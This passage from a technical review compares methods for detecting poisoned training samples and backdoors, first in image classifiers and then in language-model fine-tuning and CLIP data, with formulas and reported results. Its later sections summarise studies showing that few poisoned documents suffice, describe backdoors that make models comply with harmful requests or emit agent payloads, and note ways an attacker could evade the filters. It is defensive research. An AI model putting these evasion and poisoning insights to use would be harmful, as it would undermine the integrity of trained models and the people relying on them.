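1. Train a network as usual and record every sample's loss after each epoch. Keep only the part of the curve after the validation loss has levelled off. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, that meant epochs 93 to 120.
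2. Compress each curve into a shorter list of numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to squeeze its input and reconstruct it.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which expresses the list as a sum of waves, and record the amplitude and phase of each wave.
4. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and treats stragglers as outliers.

A small example shows what a spectrum can add. Suppose one sample's loss over four epochs is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and another's is 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0. Both average 0.1. The Fourier amplitudes are 0.4, 0, 0, 0 for the steady curve and 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0 for the fluctuating one, so the fluctuation gets an entry of its own. (Telltale transforms the compressed curve, so its entries don't correspond to fluctuations over epochs quite so directly.)

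DBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance, so it avoids the forced split that caused problems for activation clustering. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Telltale flagged 1.24% of the images. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with k-means set to two clusters, the share rose to 51%.

The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, with the precision that follows from each pair of rates.

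| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poison caught | Clean flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% | 86% |
| WaNet | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% | 96% |
| Source-specific patch | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% | 76% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 95.3% | 1.97% | 13% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% | 7% |

Against Narcissus, Telltale removed 24 of the 25 poisoned images along with about 300 clean ones, a small loss for removing a backdoor that worked 98% of the time. It missed 67 WaNet samples, but the backdoored network did not assign 40 of them to the target class, so it had apparently not learned the trigger from those 40.

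Loss exists for any task, not just classification. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger that made an age estimator output "50" for any face. Telltale caught every poisoned photo and flagged 0.04% of the clean ones. It also caught 99.4% of poisoned film reviews and 97.3% of poisoned voice commands.

It is less clear why the Fourier step helps so much. Without it, recall on a universal backdoor fell to 83.3% and the false positive rate rose to 40.1%. A Fourier transform alone keeps the relative distances between points, so if Telltale clustered the real and imaginary parts of the result, DBSCAN would find the same groups as before at a suitably rescaled radius. Converting to amplitude and phase does change the distances, which may explain the gain. It may also be that the radius, which the researchers set to 5 for their experiments, no longer suited the data once they removed the step.

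### FLARE: looking at every layer

*FLARE* objects to a broader assumption than fast learning. It argues that methods based on loss, saliency or stability under perturbation all assume the trigger is easier to learn than ordinary content. The paper tests this assumption with two kinds of attack that have no single target class. An all-to-all attack labels each poisoned image as the class after its true one, so a triggered 3 is labeled 4 and a triggered 4 is labeled 5. An untargeted attack gives each poisoned image a random label.

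The network can't learn either attack by simply associating the trigger with class 0. In the first ten epochs, attack success lagged behind accuracy on clean images. The heatmaps covered the objects instead of the trigger, and perturbing the image or the network changed predictions about as much for poisoned images as for clean ones. These attacks are useless to an attacker who wants one specific output, but they might suit one who only wants to cause errors.

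FLARE needs no clean data. It first trains a network on the suspect dataset, then describes each image using all the hidden layers. Batch normalisation stores the usual mean μ and variance σ² of every feature map, so FLARE can compute how ordinary each activation a is from the height of a bell curve:

exp( −(a − μ)² / 2σ² ) / √(2πσ²)

An unusually large or small activation gets a low value. FLARE keeps the lowest value in each feature map and joins these values across the layers into one long vector per sample. It then compresses the vectors with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together.

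Next comes clustering over the whole dataset at once. The algorithm, HDBSCAN, starts with a loose definition of a cluster and gradually requires higher density. Loose clusters break up early, while tight ones survive. FLARE measures the stability of a cluster as

κ = λₑ − λₛ

where λₛ is the density at which the cluster first appears and λₑ the density just before it splits. FLARE divides the dataset into two clusters and marks the more stable one as poison, on the reasoning that poisoned images share a trigger while clean ones vary. If both clusters appear at a density of 0.4, and one splits at 0.5 while the other holds together until 1.9, their stabilities are 0.1 and 1.5, and FLARE deletes the second.

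This can fail badly if ordinary classes also form tight clusters, as they tend to do in the deeper layers, where the network separates classes. FLARE therefore drops layers one at a time from the end until the larger cluster's stability exceeds a threshold, 0.02 by default, which it treats as a sign that the clean classes have merged. With the threshold at 0.05, FLARE flagged 34% of clean images in a label-consistent attack and 41% in an all-to-all one, but between 0.01 and 0.03 it flagged almost none.

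The main experiments tested FLARE against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning: eight with a single target, seven all-to-all and seven untargeted. FLARE caught at least 95.7% of the poisoned images in every attack except an untargeted version of WaNet, where it caught 80.5%. It never flagged more than 0.27% of clean images. None of the five rival methods caught more than 35% of the poisoned images in any all-to-all or untargeted attack. On unpoisoned datasets, FLARE removed 0.01% of CIFAR-10 and 2.89% of Tiny ImageNet.

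### AGPD: how far the gradients spread

AGPD, a filter by Yuan and colleagues, uses the same averaged gradients as Grad-CAM, the heatmap method in SentiNet. It computes them from the score of the image's given label, collects them into a vector g(x) with one entry per feature map, and uses only the vector's direction. A clean bird and a frog with a trigger may both be labelled "bird", but different changes in activation would make the network more confident in that label for each image. The gradients in a poisoned class should therefore point in a wider range of directions than in a clean class.

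For each class, the defender takes one clean reference image x₀ and finds the training image x* whose gradient points furthest away from the reference's. Let c₀ and c* be the cosines of the angles between an image's gradient and those two. The spread of the class is

ρ = √( average of (c₀ − c*)² )

If the clean images of a class all point at 0° and the poisoned ones at 120°, c₀ − c* is 1.5 for every clean image and −1.5 for every poisoned one, so ρ is 1.5. In a clean class with half its images at 0° and half at 20°, ρ is only 0.06. AGPD reports a class as poisoned if its spread is an outlier among the classes, using the same cut-off of e² as SCAn. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, so none stands out and the defender uses a fixed limit of 0.3 instead.

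Within a reported class, each image gets a closeness score:

s = (1 − c*) / ( (1 − c*) + (1 − c₀) )

An image scores 1 if it points the same way as the clean reference and 0 if it points the same way as x*. AGPD deletes images that score below 0.05, finds a new x* and repeats until nothing is left. It then goes back to the round at which the distribution of scores had settled and keeps only the deletions made before that round. In the example above, an image at 110° scores 0.01, so AGPD deletes it in the first round.

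Yuan and colleagues gave AGPD ten clean images per class. At 10% poisoning, or 5% for clean-label attacks, it caught an average of 96.7% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet, and flagged less than 0.2% of clean images. With one clean image per class, it still caught more than 90% of the poison for many attacks.

They also tried to defeat it by faintly blending a trigger into images that already belonged to the target class, which keeps the gradients closer together. The standard version caught none of these images, although the backdoor worked on 88% of triggered inputs at the strongest setting. Averaging over the 200 furthest images instead of one raised recall to almost 100%. The same change worked as well against a weaker trigger that succeeded 51% of the time, but it also flagged 11% of clean images.

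### SCR: subtracting what clean images can explain

Yang and colleagues' own method, SCR, addresses the problem that made spectral signatures fail on a stretched class, where ordinary variation hides the poison. SCR tries to remove that variation from each image individually. Let h be the activation vector of a suspect image and h₁, …, h₃₀ those of 30 clean images from the same class. SCR looks for the mixture of clean images that comes closest to h:

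minimise ‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖², with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αⱼ = 1

The second term penalizes solutions that rely on only a few references. The residual, r = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, is the part of h that the clean images don't explain.

For example, suppose there are three activations per image, two references at (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and λ is zero. A clean image at (3, 1, 0) has a residual of zero because it is three parts the first reference and one part the second. Two poisoned images at (1, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 2) differ from each other but leave the same residual, (0, 0, 2). An unusual clean image at (6, 0, 0) lies beyond the references and leaves a residual of (2, 0, 0), which is as long as the poisoned images' residual but points in a different direction.

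SCR therefore searches each class for a shared direction. It models the residuals as a mixture of two bell-shaped clouds, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift u:

p(r) = (1 − π) N(0, I) + π N(u, I)

Some shift will fit even a clean class, so SCR compares the size of u across classes and examines only the classes where it is more than ten median absolute deviations above the median. In those classes, an image's score is the component of its residual along u. The threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean score of the 30 references, each reconstructed from the other 29.

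When Yang and colleagues scored images by the length of the residual instead of its direction, average recall on CIFAR-100 fell from 99.9% to 16.0%. When they skipped the comparison between classes, recall hardly changed, but SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images. The comparison assumes that most classes are clean, which would not be true in an all-to-all attack, and they restrict SCR to attacks with a single target.

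### The November 2026 comparison

Yang and colleagues ran SCR and eight other detectors against twelve attacks (eight dirty-label and four clean-label) on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they left out three clean-label attacks that did not reach 80% attack success there. Most poisoning rates were 1% or 5%, and the lowest was 0.1%. The network was a ResNet-18, and each figure is the mean of ten runs.

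Two of the detectors are new here. Confusion training mixes deliberately mislabelled clean samples into training, so the network can no longer fit ordinary images but still fits the poisoned ones. SAM-Beatrix runs Beatrix on a network trained in a way that strengthens the backdoor's activations. FLARE used no clean images, and neither did SPECTRE, which was given the target class and the number of poisoned samples. Every other method had 30 clean images per class.

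| Detector | CIFAR-10: poison caught / clean flagged | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% |
| SPECTRE | 85.95% / 3.09% | 65.58% / 0.59% | 66.13% / 0.29% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.17% / 5.01% | 68.82% / 5.05% | 77.82% / 5.04% |
| Beatrix | 81.17% / 3.88% | 37.40% / 3.73% | 53.73% / 10.55% |
| Confusion training | 80.27% / 2.84% | 61.95% / 1.31% | 87.00% / 1.23% |
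| PSBD | 74.07% / 19.94% | 54.76% / 2.46% | 53.02% / 4.08% |
| AGPD | 71.19% / 4.08% | 43.32% / 0.18% | 63.93% / 15.77% |
| FLARE | 41.25% / 10.25% | 52.69% / 1.08% | 33.26% / 0.25% |
| SCAn | 39.99% / 0.00% | 65.91% / 0.00% | 65.73% / 0.00% |

SCR caught at least 98% of the poison in all 30 settings, while each of the other methods failed badly at least once on every dataset. PSBD achieved its recall on CIFAR-10 while wrongly flagging about a fifth of the clean images. SCAn's averages combine runs where it found the poisoned class and caught at least 90% of the poison with no false alarms, and runs where it missed the class and scored zero.

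SCR deletes images only from classes that look suspicious, so its false alarms are unevenly spread. Against a blended trigger at 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 550 clean images. If they all came from the target class, that class lost 11% of its clean images, although the threshold is set to remove 1%. Against TaCT, the class would have lost more than half. After retraining, accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images, which barely affects overall accuracy. The filtering did remove the backdoors, with average attack success after retraining of 0.08% on CIFAR-100 and 0.12% on Tiny ImageNet.

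### Why FLARE's two sets of results disagree

Both FLARE's designers and Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and several of the attacks are the same.

| Attack | FLARE's own test, 10% poison: caught / flagged | Retest: caught / flagged | Poisoning rate in retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 0.00% | 7.00% / 0.20% | 1% |
| Blended image | 100% / 0.02% | 97.80% / 0.00% | 1% |
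| Label-consistent | 100% / 0.00% | 100% / 0.00% | 1% |
| WaNet | 98.14% / 0.00% | 1.40% / 9.32% | 5% |
| Sample-specific trigger | 99.98% / 0.01% | 0.88% / 49.66% | 5% |

The retest's lower poisoning rates, which give a cluster fewer points, can't fully explain the difference in results. They may account for the BadNets result, since the retest used a 1% rate and FLARE's designers never went below 2%. But at the same 1% rate, FLARE caught every BadNets sample on Tiny ImageNet in the retest. For the sample-specific attack, FLARE's designers found recall close to 100% at every poisoning rate they tried from 2% to 10%, while the retest found 0.88% at 5%.

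In most of its failures in the retest, FLARE flagged close to 10% or 20% of the clean images on CIFAR-10, about 1% on CIFAR-100 and about 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. These shares match one or two whole classes out of 10, one out of 100 and one out of 200, so FLARE probably mistook an ordinary class for the poison, an error that dropping the deeper layers should prevent. In the last row of the table, it flagged half of the dataset, which would be about five classes. If this explanation is right, the poison may well have been visible in the activations, and FLARE chose the wrong cluster. Its default threshold of 0.02 may suit the networks its designers trained better than others.

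The choice of attacks also favours each side's own method. Of the 22 attacks used to test FLARE, 14 were all-to-all or untargeted, and FLARE beat its rivals most clearly on these. Yang and colleagues included no such attacks because SCR isn't built for them. FLARE's test against Adap-Patch was also not very demanding. Its reported recall of 92.1% was with 10% of the data poisoned, or 5,000 images, far more than the 150 in Qi and colleagues' main experiment.

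### The rivals' scores move as well

SPECTRE's low averages on the two larger datasets are partly due to small classes. Each class of Tiny ImageNet has 500 images, so poisoning 1% of the dataset puts 1,000 poisoned images into a class with 500 clean ones. SPECTRE relies on poison being the minority in a class. With a BadNets trigger, it caught 50.8% of the poison and flagged 0.50% of the clean data, or 508 poisoned images and about 495 clean ones, nearly every clean image in the class. It evidently treated the clean images as the outliers. SPECTRE was given the target class and the number of poisons, but this didn't help because neither shows which group is poisoned.

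The table probably overstates SPECTRE's average false positive rate on CIFAR-10, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. In ten of the twelve tests, SPECTRE deleted as many samples as there were poisons, as expected if Yang and colleagues gave it that number, and in another it deleted slightly fewer. In the remaining test, against the clean-label attack COMBAT, the printed rate of 32.90% would mean that it deleted more than 15,000 clean samples. A rate of 3.29% would make its total deletions equal the number of poisons. Correcting the rate would lower the average from 3.09% to about 0.6%.

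Other methods' scores vary just as much from paper to paper:

- Activation clustering caught 99.5% of BadNets samples in *FLARE* and none in Yuan and colleagues' tests, both on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. With the target class about half poisoned, deleting the smaller cluster is close to a coin toss. In FLARE's own tests, the same rule caught none of the samples with a blended trigger.
- Activation clustering also caught none of the Adap-Patch samples in Qi and colleagues' experiments, but 91.7% in *RPP*.
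- ASSET, a filter that trains a network to have low loss on clean reference data and high loss on poison, caught 3.2% of BadNets samples when Yuan and colleagues ran it on a PreAct-ResNet-18. When they switched to a plain ResNet-18, which differs mainly in the order of operations within each block, it caught 90.7%.
- Confusion training caught 93.5% of Adap-Blend samples on CIFAR-10 in Gao and colleagues' tests with 0.3% poisoning, but none in Yang and colleagues' tests with 1%.

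The attack is unlikely to explain the last of these results, since more poison should make detection easier. Confusion training has many settings, and researchers testing a rival's method have less reason to tune them than its designers had. Telltale, FLARE, AGPD and SCR each performed best in the paper that introduced it. This need not involve any unfairness, because researchers develop a method against certain attacks, networks and poisoning rates, and then evaluate it on much the same set. The retest is good evidence that FLARE and AGPD are more fragile than their own papers suggest, but weaker evidence that SCR is not, because no other group has retested SCR. Yang and colleagues did not include Telltale, so the evidence for it also comes mainly from its designers' experiments.

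### What a few clean images buy

In the comparison, SCR had clean data and FLARE did not, but how a method uses clean data matters more than whether it has any. AGPD, Beatrix, PSBD and confusion training had the same 30 images per class as SCR, and none of them averaged above 87% on any dataset. When Yang and colleagues replaced SCR's individual mixtures with the plain average of the 30 references, recall on Tiny ImageNet fell from 99.8% to 44.4%. Using only the closest reference reduced it to zero.

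A defender can use clean images to tell which of two groups is the poison. In Yuan and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet experiments, the target class had about 20 poisoned images for every clean one, and AGPD still deleted the right group because its reference image was clean. One clean image per class may be enough for this, but setting a threshold takes more, because the defender has to estimate the normal range of clean scores. SCR had poor recall with very small reference sets. Its recall levelled off at around 30 images per class, and further images mainly reduced false alarms.

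Thirty images per class make up 0.6% of CIFAR-10 but 6% of Tiny ImageNet. The requirement can also be met only if the data are divided into classes, a condition that SCR and AGPD share. Telltale and FLARE cluster the whole dataset at once and need neither the references nor a list of classes.

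## Filtering fine-tuning data for language models (2022–2026)

SCR and AGPD search for poison one class at a time, but most data for fine-tuning language models has no classes. A typical sample is a question with a written answer, and every answer may be different. A language model also produces much more output than an image classifier. It produces a list of probabilities for every token of its answer, instead of one list per picture, and each list covers tens of thousands of possible tokens.

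### Words, sentences, grammar and style

An attacker can insert a trigger into text, such as the rare string "cf" or the irrelevant sentence "I watch this 3D movie". Other attacks rewrite the whole text to fit one grammatical template or to imitate the style of the Bible, so the poisoned samples need not share any words.

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) measured how backdoor triggers change the perplexity of film reviews. Perplexity is high when a language model gives a text a low probability. Rare words raised the average perplexity by 413, but an added sentence lowered it by 142 and a grammatical template lowered it by 167. A filter that looks for unnatural wording could therefore miss the sentence and template triggers.

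Perturbing the text is unreliable too. Gao and colleagues reported good results for STRIP on film reviews. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) retested it on film reviews with four language models in *DUP*, and its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.55 for every attack, hardly better than guessing. Their own detector measures how hidden states change from layer to layer and how far they lie from normal ones. It averaged 0.98 across three datasets, but it is a run-time check and needs clean samples.

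### CUBE: clustering hidden states

Cui and colleagues also proposed a training-set filter, CUBE, that needs no clean data:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset and record its last hidden state for every sample.
2. Reduce each hidden state to ten numbers with UMAP.
3. Cluster the samples with HDBSCAN.
4. Keep only the largest cluster for each label and delete everything else.

FLARE later used the same two algorithms on images. Cui and colleagues tested CUBE using BERT, a small language model, and film reviews labelled positive or negative, 10% of which were poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining. The last column shows the result of removing exactly the poisoned samples.

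| Trigger | No defence | STRIP as a filter | CUBE | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 99.8% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 28.6% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Grammatical template | 86.1% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Bible style | 77.3% | 83.5% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Some attacks appear to succeed even after perfect filtering, because rewriting a review can make an ordinary classifier misclassify it. For most triggers, CUBE's attack success rate was close to that of a perfect filter. For Bible style it was lower, probably because of variation between training runs.

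CUBE's last step depends on labels. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran CUBE on four question-answering datasets with free-form answers, using the open model Llama-2-7B. CUBE caught every poisoned sample but also deleted many clean ones. On FreebaseQA with rare-word triggers, its F1 was 39%, which implies that it deleted about a third of the clean samples. On CoQA with an added sentence as the trigger, it deleted about half of the dataset, which explains why training on the remainder took 120 minutes instead of 252. Wu and colleagues found that the clean samples formed clusters that were far apart, so keeping only the largest cluster discards good data.

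### GraCeFul: clustering gradients before training

Training a large model twice, once to find the poison and once to use the cleaned data, is expensive. Wu and colleagues therefore designed GraCeFul to run before any fine-tuning. It uses the gradient of each sample's loss with respect to the weights of the output layer, which turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. (AGPD also uses gradients, but takes them with respect to an image classifier's activations.) The steps are as follows:

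1. Compute the output-layer gradient for one sample at a time.
2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient matrix as a sum of waves.
3. Keep the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each side, or 1/64 of the numbers, and compress them to 32 with principal component analysis.
4. Split the samples into two clusters according to the angles between these vectors, and delete the smaller cluster.

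They expected a difference because a backdoor maps many inputs to one output, which is simpler than the normal task, and earlier work had found that networks learn such a mapping faster at low frequencies. With 10% poisoning, GraCeFul caught between 87.4% and 100% of the poisoned samples in 12 combinations of dataset and attack. Its F1 was at least 93%, and attack success after fine-tuning was zero in every case. In the worst case, on the WebQA dataset, it missed about 43 of the 340 poisoned samples, evidently too few to plant the backdoor. GraCeFul took 40 minutes to filter CoQA, while CUBE took 114.

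The choice of layer matters. When Wu and colleagues took gradients from the first attention layer instead of the output layer, the backdoor still worked 60% to 99% of the time. Replacing the clustering algorithm made almost no difference.

Like activation clustering, GraCeFul always splits the data into two groups and discards the smaller one, so it deletes data even from an unpoisoned dataset and keeps the poisoned samples if they are the majority.

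### GradSentry: scoring each gradient on its own

GradSentry avoids clustering by giving each sample a score that does not depend on the other samples. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, released it in May 2026. Like GraCeFul, it starts from the output-layer gradient, which for an ordinary language-modelling loss is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

Here t runs over the tokens that count towards the loss, hₜ is the hidden state at token t, and pₜ is the model's list of probabilities for that token. The vector eₜ has a 1 in the entry for the token that appears in the training sample and 0 in all others. The gradient is therefore a sum of terms, one per token, each with a single direction.

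To save computation, GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of the gradient matrix's rows and columns. This corner holds the gradient for the first eighth of the vocabulary. GraCeFul keeps a corner of the same size but applies the cosine transform first, so its corner holds low frequencies.

GradSentry then computes the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure the strength of the matrix along its main directions. It divides each by their total and takes the normalised entropy:

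qⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

H = − Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ / log 16

The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies along one direction and 1 if all 16 directions are equally strong. For example, one sample's gradient might have singular values of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, with the other eleven equal to zero. Their shares of the total, 16, are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, which give an entropy of 1.875 bits. Dividing by log₂ 16, or 4, gives a score of 0.47. A second sample has eight singular values of 2 and eight of zero, which also add up to 16. Its entropy is 3 bits, so its score is 0.75, higher than the first because its gradient is spread over more directions.

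Poisoned samples tend to have higher scores. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the gradient spreading over more directions, because the model must learn both the normal answer and the link between the trigger and the malicious text.

To set the threshold, GradSentry places a small bell curve on every score in the dataset and adds them up. If the density has a peak at low scores and another at high scores, the threshold is the lowest point between them. If there is no clear valley between two peaks, GradSentry uses 0.7, which corresponds to about seven equally strong directions. In the example, this threshold would keep the first sample and delete the second.

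### Full recall, and what it cost

Zhao and colleagues tested four attacks (rare words, an added sentence, words split between parts of the input, and Bible-style text) on four question-answering datasets, using Llama-2-7B with 10% poisoning. In all 16 settings, GradSentry caught every poisoned sample and attack success after fine-tuning was 0%. Without a defence, attack success was above 90% in 14 settings. The table gives ranges over the four attacks, along with the share of samples that each filter removed from an unpoisoned dataset.

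| Dataset | GradSentry precision | GradSentry F1 | GraCeFul F1 | Unpoisoned data removed by GradSentry | Unpoisoned data removed by GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 54–58% | 69.7–73.4% | 93.9–94.6% | 10.6% | 47.5% |
| FreebaseQA | over 99% | 99.8–99.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| CoQA | over 99% | 99.6–99.7% | 99.5–100% | 0.1% | 22.4% |
| NQ | 95% | 97.4–97.7% | 99.2–99.8% | 0.6% | 8.3% |

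On WebQA with rare-word triggers, GradSentry has perfect recall but an F1 of 71.5%, which implies a precision of about 56%. For every 1,000 samples, it deletes the 100 poisoned ones and about 80 of the 900 clean ones. Filtering barely changes the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which is 39.7% with it and 39.4% without.

GradSentry's main advantage over clustering is that it works even when poisoned samples are the majority or do not form a group. Its recall was 100% at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. At poisoning rates above 50%, its average F1 was 98.8%, while the F1 scores of CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less. At poisoning rates of 5% and below, GradSentry's average F1 was 82.4%. It is also fast, taking 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample.

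The filter's recall and F1 were the same when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights as when they fine-tuned only a small added set. This match is not very informative, because the filter scores the data before either kind of fine-tuning begins.

The threshold does not transfer well between models. On FreebaseQA, the best value was around 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral but often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. On WebQA, it was about 0.82 for Llama-2-7B. The fallback of 0.7 would therefore suit some models but delete too much clean data with others.

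### What is the signal detecting?

Unlike most earlier filters, GraCeFul and GradSentry take their signal from a model that has not yet been trained on the poisoned data. They can therefore detect only samples that already produce unusual signals in a model without the backdoor.

The most obvious place to look for poisoned samples is in the answers. In every attack that Wu et al. and Zhao et al. used, the attacker appended the same text to the correct answer, inviting the reader to click a malicious link for more information. At 10% poisoning, 500 of the 5,000 answers in FreebaseQA would end with identical words, so a defender could find them by counting repeated phrases.

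Answer length may also contribute. If the loss counts only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, an answer of n tokens gives a gradient with at most n non-zero singular values, so its score cannot exceed log n / log 16. A three-token answer scores at most 0.40, and no answer of six tokens or fewer can reach 0.7. The malicious text adds roughly a dozen tokens to answers that are often just a name or a date, so high entropy could partly reflect a longer answer, whether or not the sample contains a backdoor. Testing GradSentry on clean data with long answers, such as essays or code, would help settle this.

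Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, showed that wording alone can reveal backdoor samples. Their filter, RFTC, uses no internal signal from the target model. For a translation dataset, it first runs every input through a small separate translation model. It then splits the dataset's translation into sentences and checks how many two-word sequences in each sentence also appear in the small model's output. If any sentence has too few, RFTC treats the sample as suspicious. For example, if "Get out of my way!" is appended to the translation of a text about office work, that sentence will share almost no two-word sequences with the small model's output.

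Many harmless translations also differ from the small model's version, so RFTC clusters the suspicious responses by their words. It gives most weight to words that are frequent in one response but rare in the others, then runs k-means with up to ten clusters. Because poisoned responses repeat the same phrase while harmless ones vary, RFTC treats the loosest cluster as clean and deletes the rest. On two Chinese–English datasets, it caught 96.2% to 99.8% of the poisoned samples with a false positive rate of 0.0%, and attack success fell to zero. Because RFTC doesn't search for the trigger, it worked as well against grammatical triggers as against rare words.

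GraCeFul did much worse in the same experiments. On one of the two datasets, it caught only 49.3% of the samples with rare-word triggers and 34.0% of those with word pairs, and the backdoors still worked on 78.8% and 87.4% of triggered inputs, respectively. It caught 97.6% of the samples with a grammatical trigger, possibly because there was only one grammatical template but three trigger words and three word pairs. If each trigger had its own malicious phrase, the poisoned samples would form several clusters, and a filter that deletes one cluster could miss the others. Finding one cluster in three would give a recall of about a third, close to the 34.0% for word pairs. But GraCeFul caught all of the word-pair samples on the other dataset, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

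Poisoned answers do not have to resemble one another. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, so each poisoned answer addresses a different request. Poisoning 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or 90 samples in a training set of 24,500, gave an attack success rate above 90%. Such an attack could reverse RFTC's assumption, because refusals tend to use similar wording while harmful answers vary. RFTC might then delete the refusals and keep the poisoned samples. The effect on GradSentry is hard to predict without a test.

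Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works. The attacker adds ordinary sentences to the question and mixes part of the correct answer with the malicious text. GradSentry still caught every poisoned sample, but the attacker left the wording of the malicious text unchanged. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could instead optimise the poisoned text directly for low entropy, and they limit their claim of robustness to the attack they tried.

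### How few poisoned samples are enough?

The lowest poisoning rate in the GradSentry experiments was 1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that an attacker may need a far lower rate. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

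The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

That result concerns pretraining, whereas CUBE, GraCeFul and GradSentry filter fine-tuning data, so the same study's fine-tuning experiments are a fairer comparison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch from English to German after a trigger. Attack success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. They saw the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned samples needed depends on the training settings. In a 1,000-sample dataset, it ranged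 from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate.

GradSentry has already been tested with 50 poisoned samples, which were 1% of a 5,000-sample dataset. But in a dataset of 100,000, 90 poisoned samples are only 0.09%, and false alarms become the main problem. If GradSentry caught all 90 but also removed clean samples at the rate measured on unpoisoned WebQA, it would delete about 10,600 clean samples, and its precision would be below 1%. At the FreebaseQA rate, it would delete only about 60, for a precision of 60%. The threshold could also fail, because 90 high scores make a very small bump in the density, which the upper tail of the clean scores could hide.

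*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, so Souly and colleagues' result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also found that later training can weaken a backdoor. Attack success fell below 30% after they fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of the correct behaviour, which was answering German questions in English. However, a defender would have to know which behaviour to correct.

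A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a more durable backdoor. The experiment poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data to make a command-line agent produce a malicious payload after a trigger. With one of the two poisoning designs, the backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and it grew stronger with model size. Because 0.1% is several hundred times the share that 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, the experiment does not show that 250 documents would have a lasting effect. But filtering fine-tuning data cannot remove this kind of backdoor, because all of that data is clean.

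## Attention as the signal in vision-language models (2025–2026)

Pretraining data is harder to filter than fine-tuning data because there is far more of it and the poison can be much rarer. Both problems affect CLIP, which learns from web images and their captions. Poisoning 0.01% of these pairs can be enough to plant a backdoor. Training places each image close to its own caption and far from other captions in a shared space. Huang, who led the work on Cognitive Distillation, and others found that poisoned images lie apart from the rest in that space. Later filters for models that answer questions about images use attention instead.

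### Outliers in CLIP's training data

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on poisoned versions of the 2.3 million captioned web images still available for download from CC3M, with "banana" as the attacker's target. They scored each image by its distance to its 16th nearest neighbour in a random batch of 2,048 samples. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image usually has no others near it. Its nearest neighbours are clean images, which are far away because the model maps images with the trigger to a separate region.

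The simplified local outlier factor compares this distance with the same distance for each of the k neighbours:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q) / d(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o of image q

If d is 0.9 for the image and 0.3 for each neighbour, the score is 3. An image in a region where images are evenly spaced scores about 1. The method doesn't need clean data or classes.

With a ResNet-50 as CLIP's image encoder, the AUROC was 99.9% for a patch trigger at 0.01% poisoning and 97.1% for a clean-label attack. With a vision transformer, the AUROC for the clean-label attack fell to 71.5%, though that attack succeeded only 19.0% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that a defender can filter the data with a ResNet-50 and train any other encoder on the remaining data. Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four GPUs, compared with 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation.

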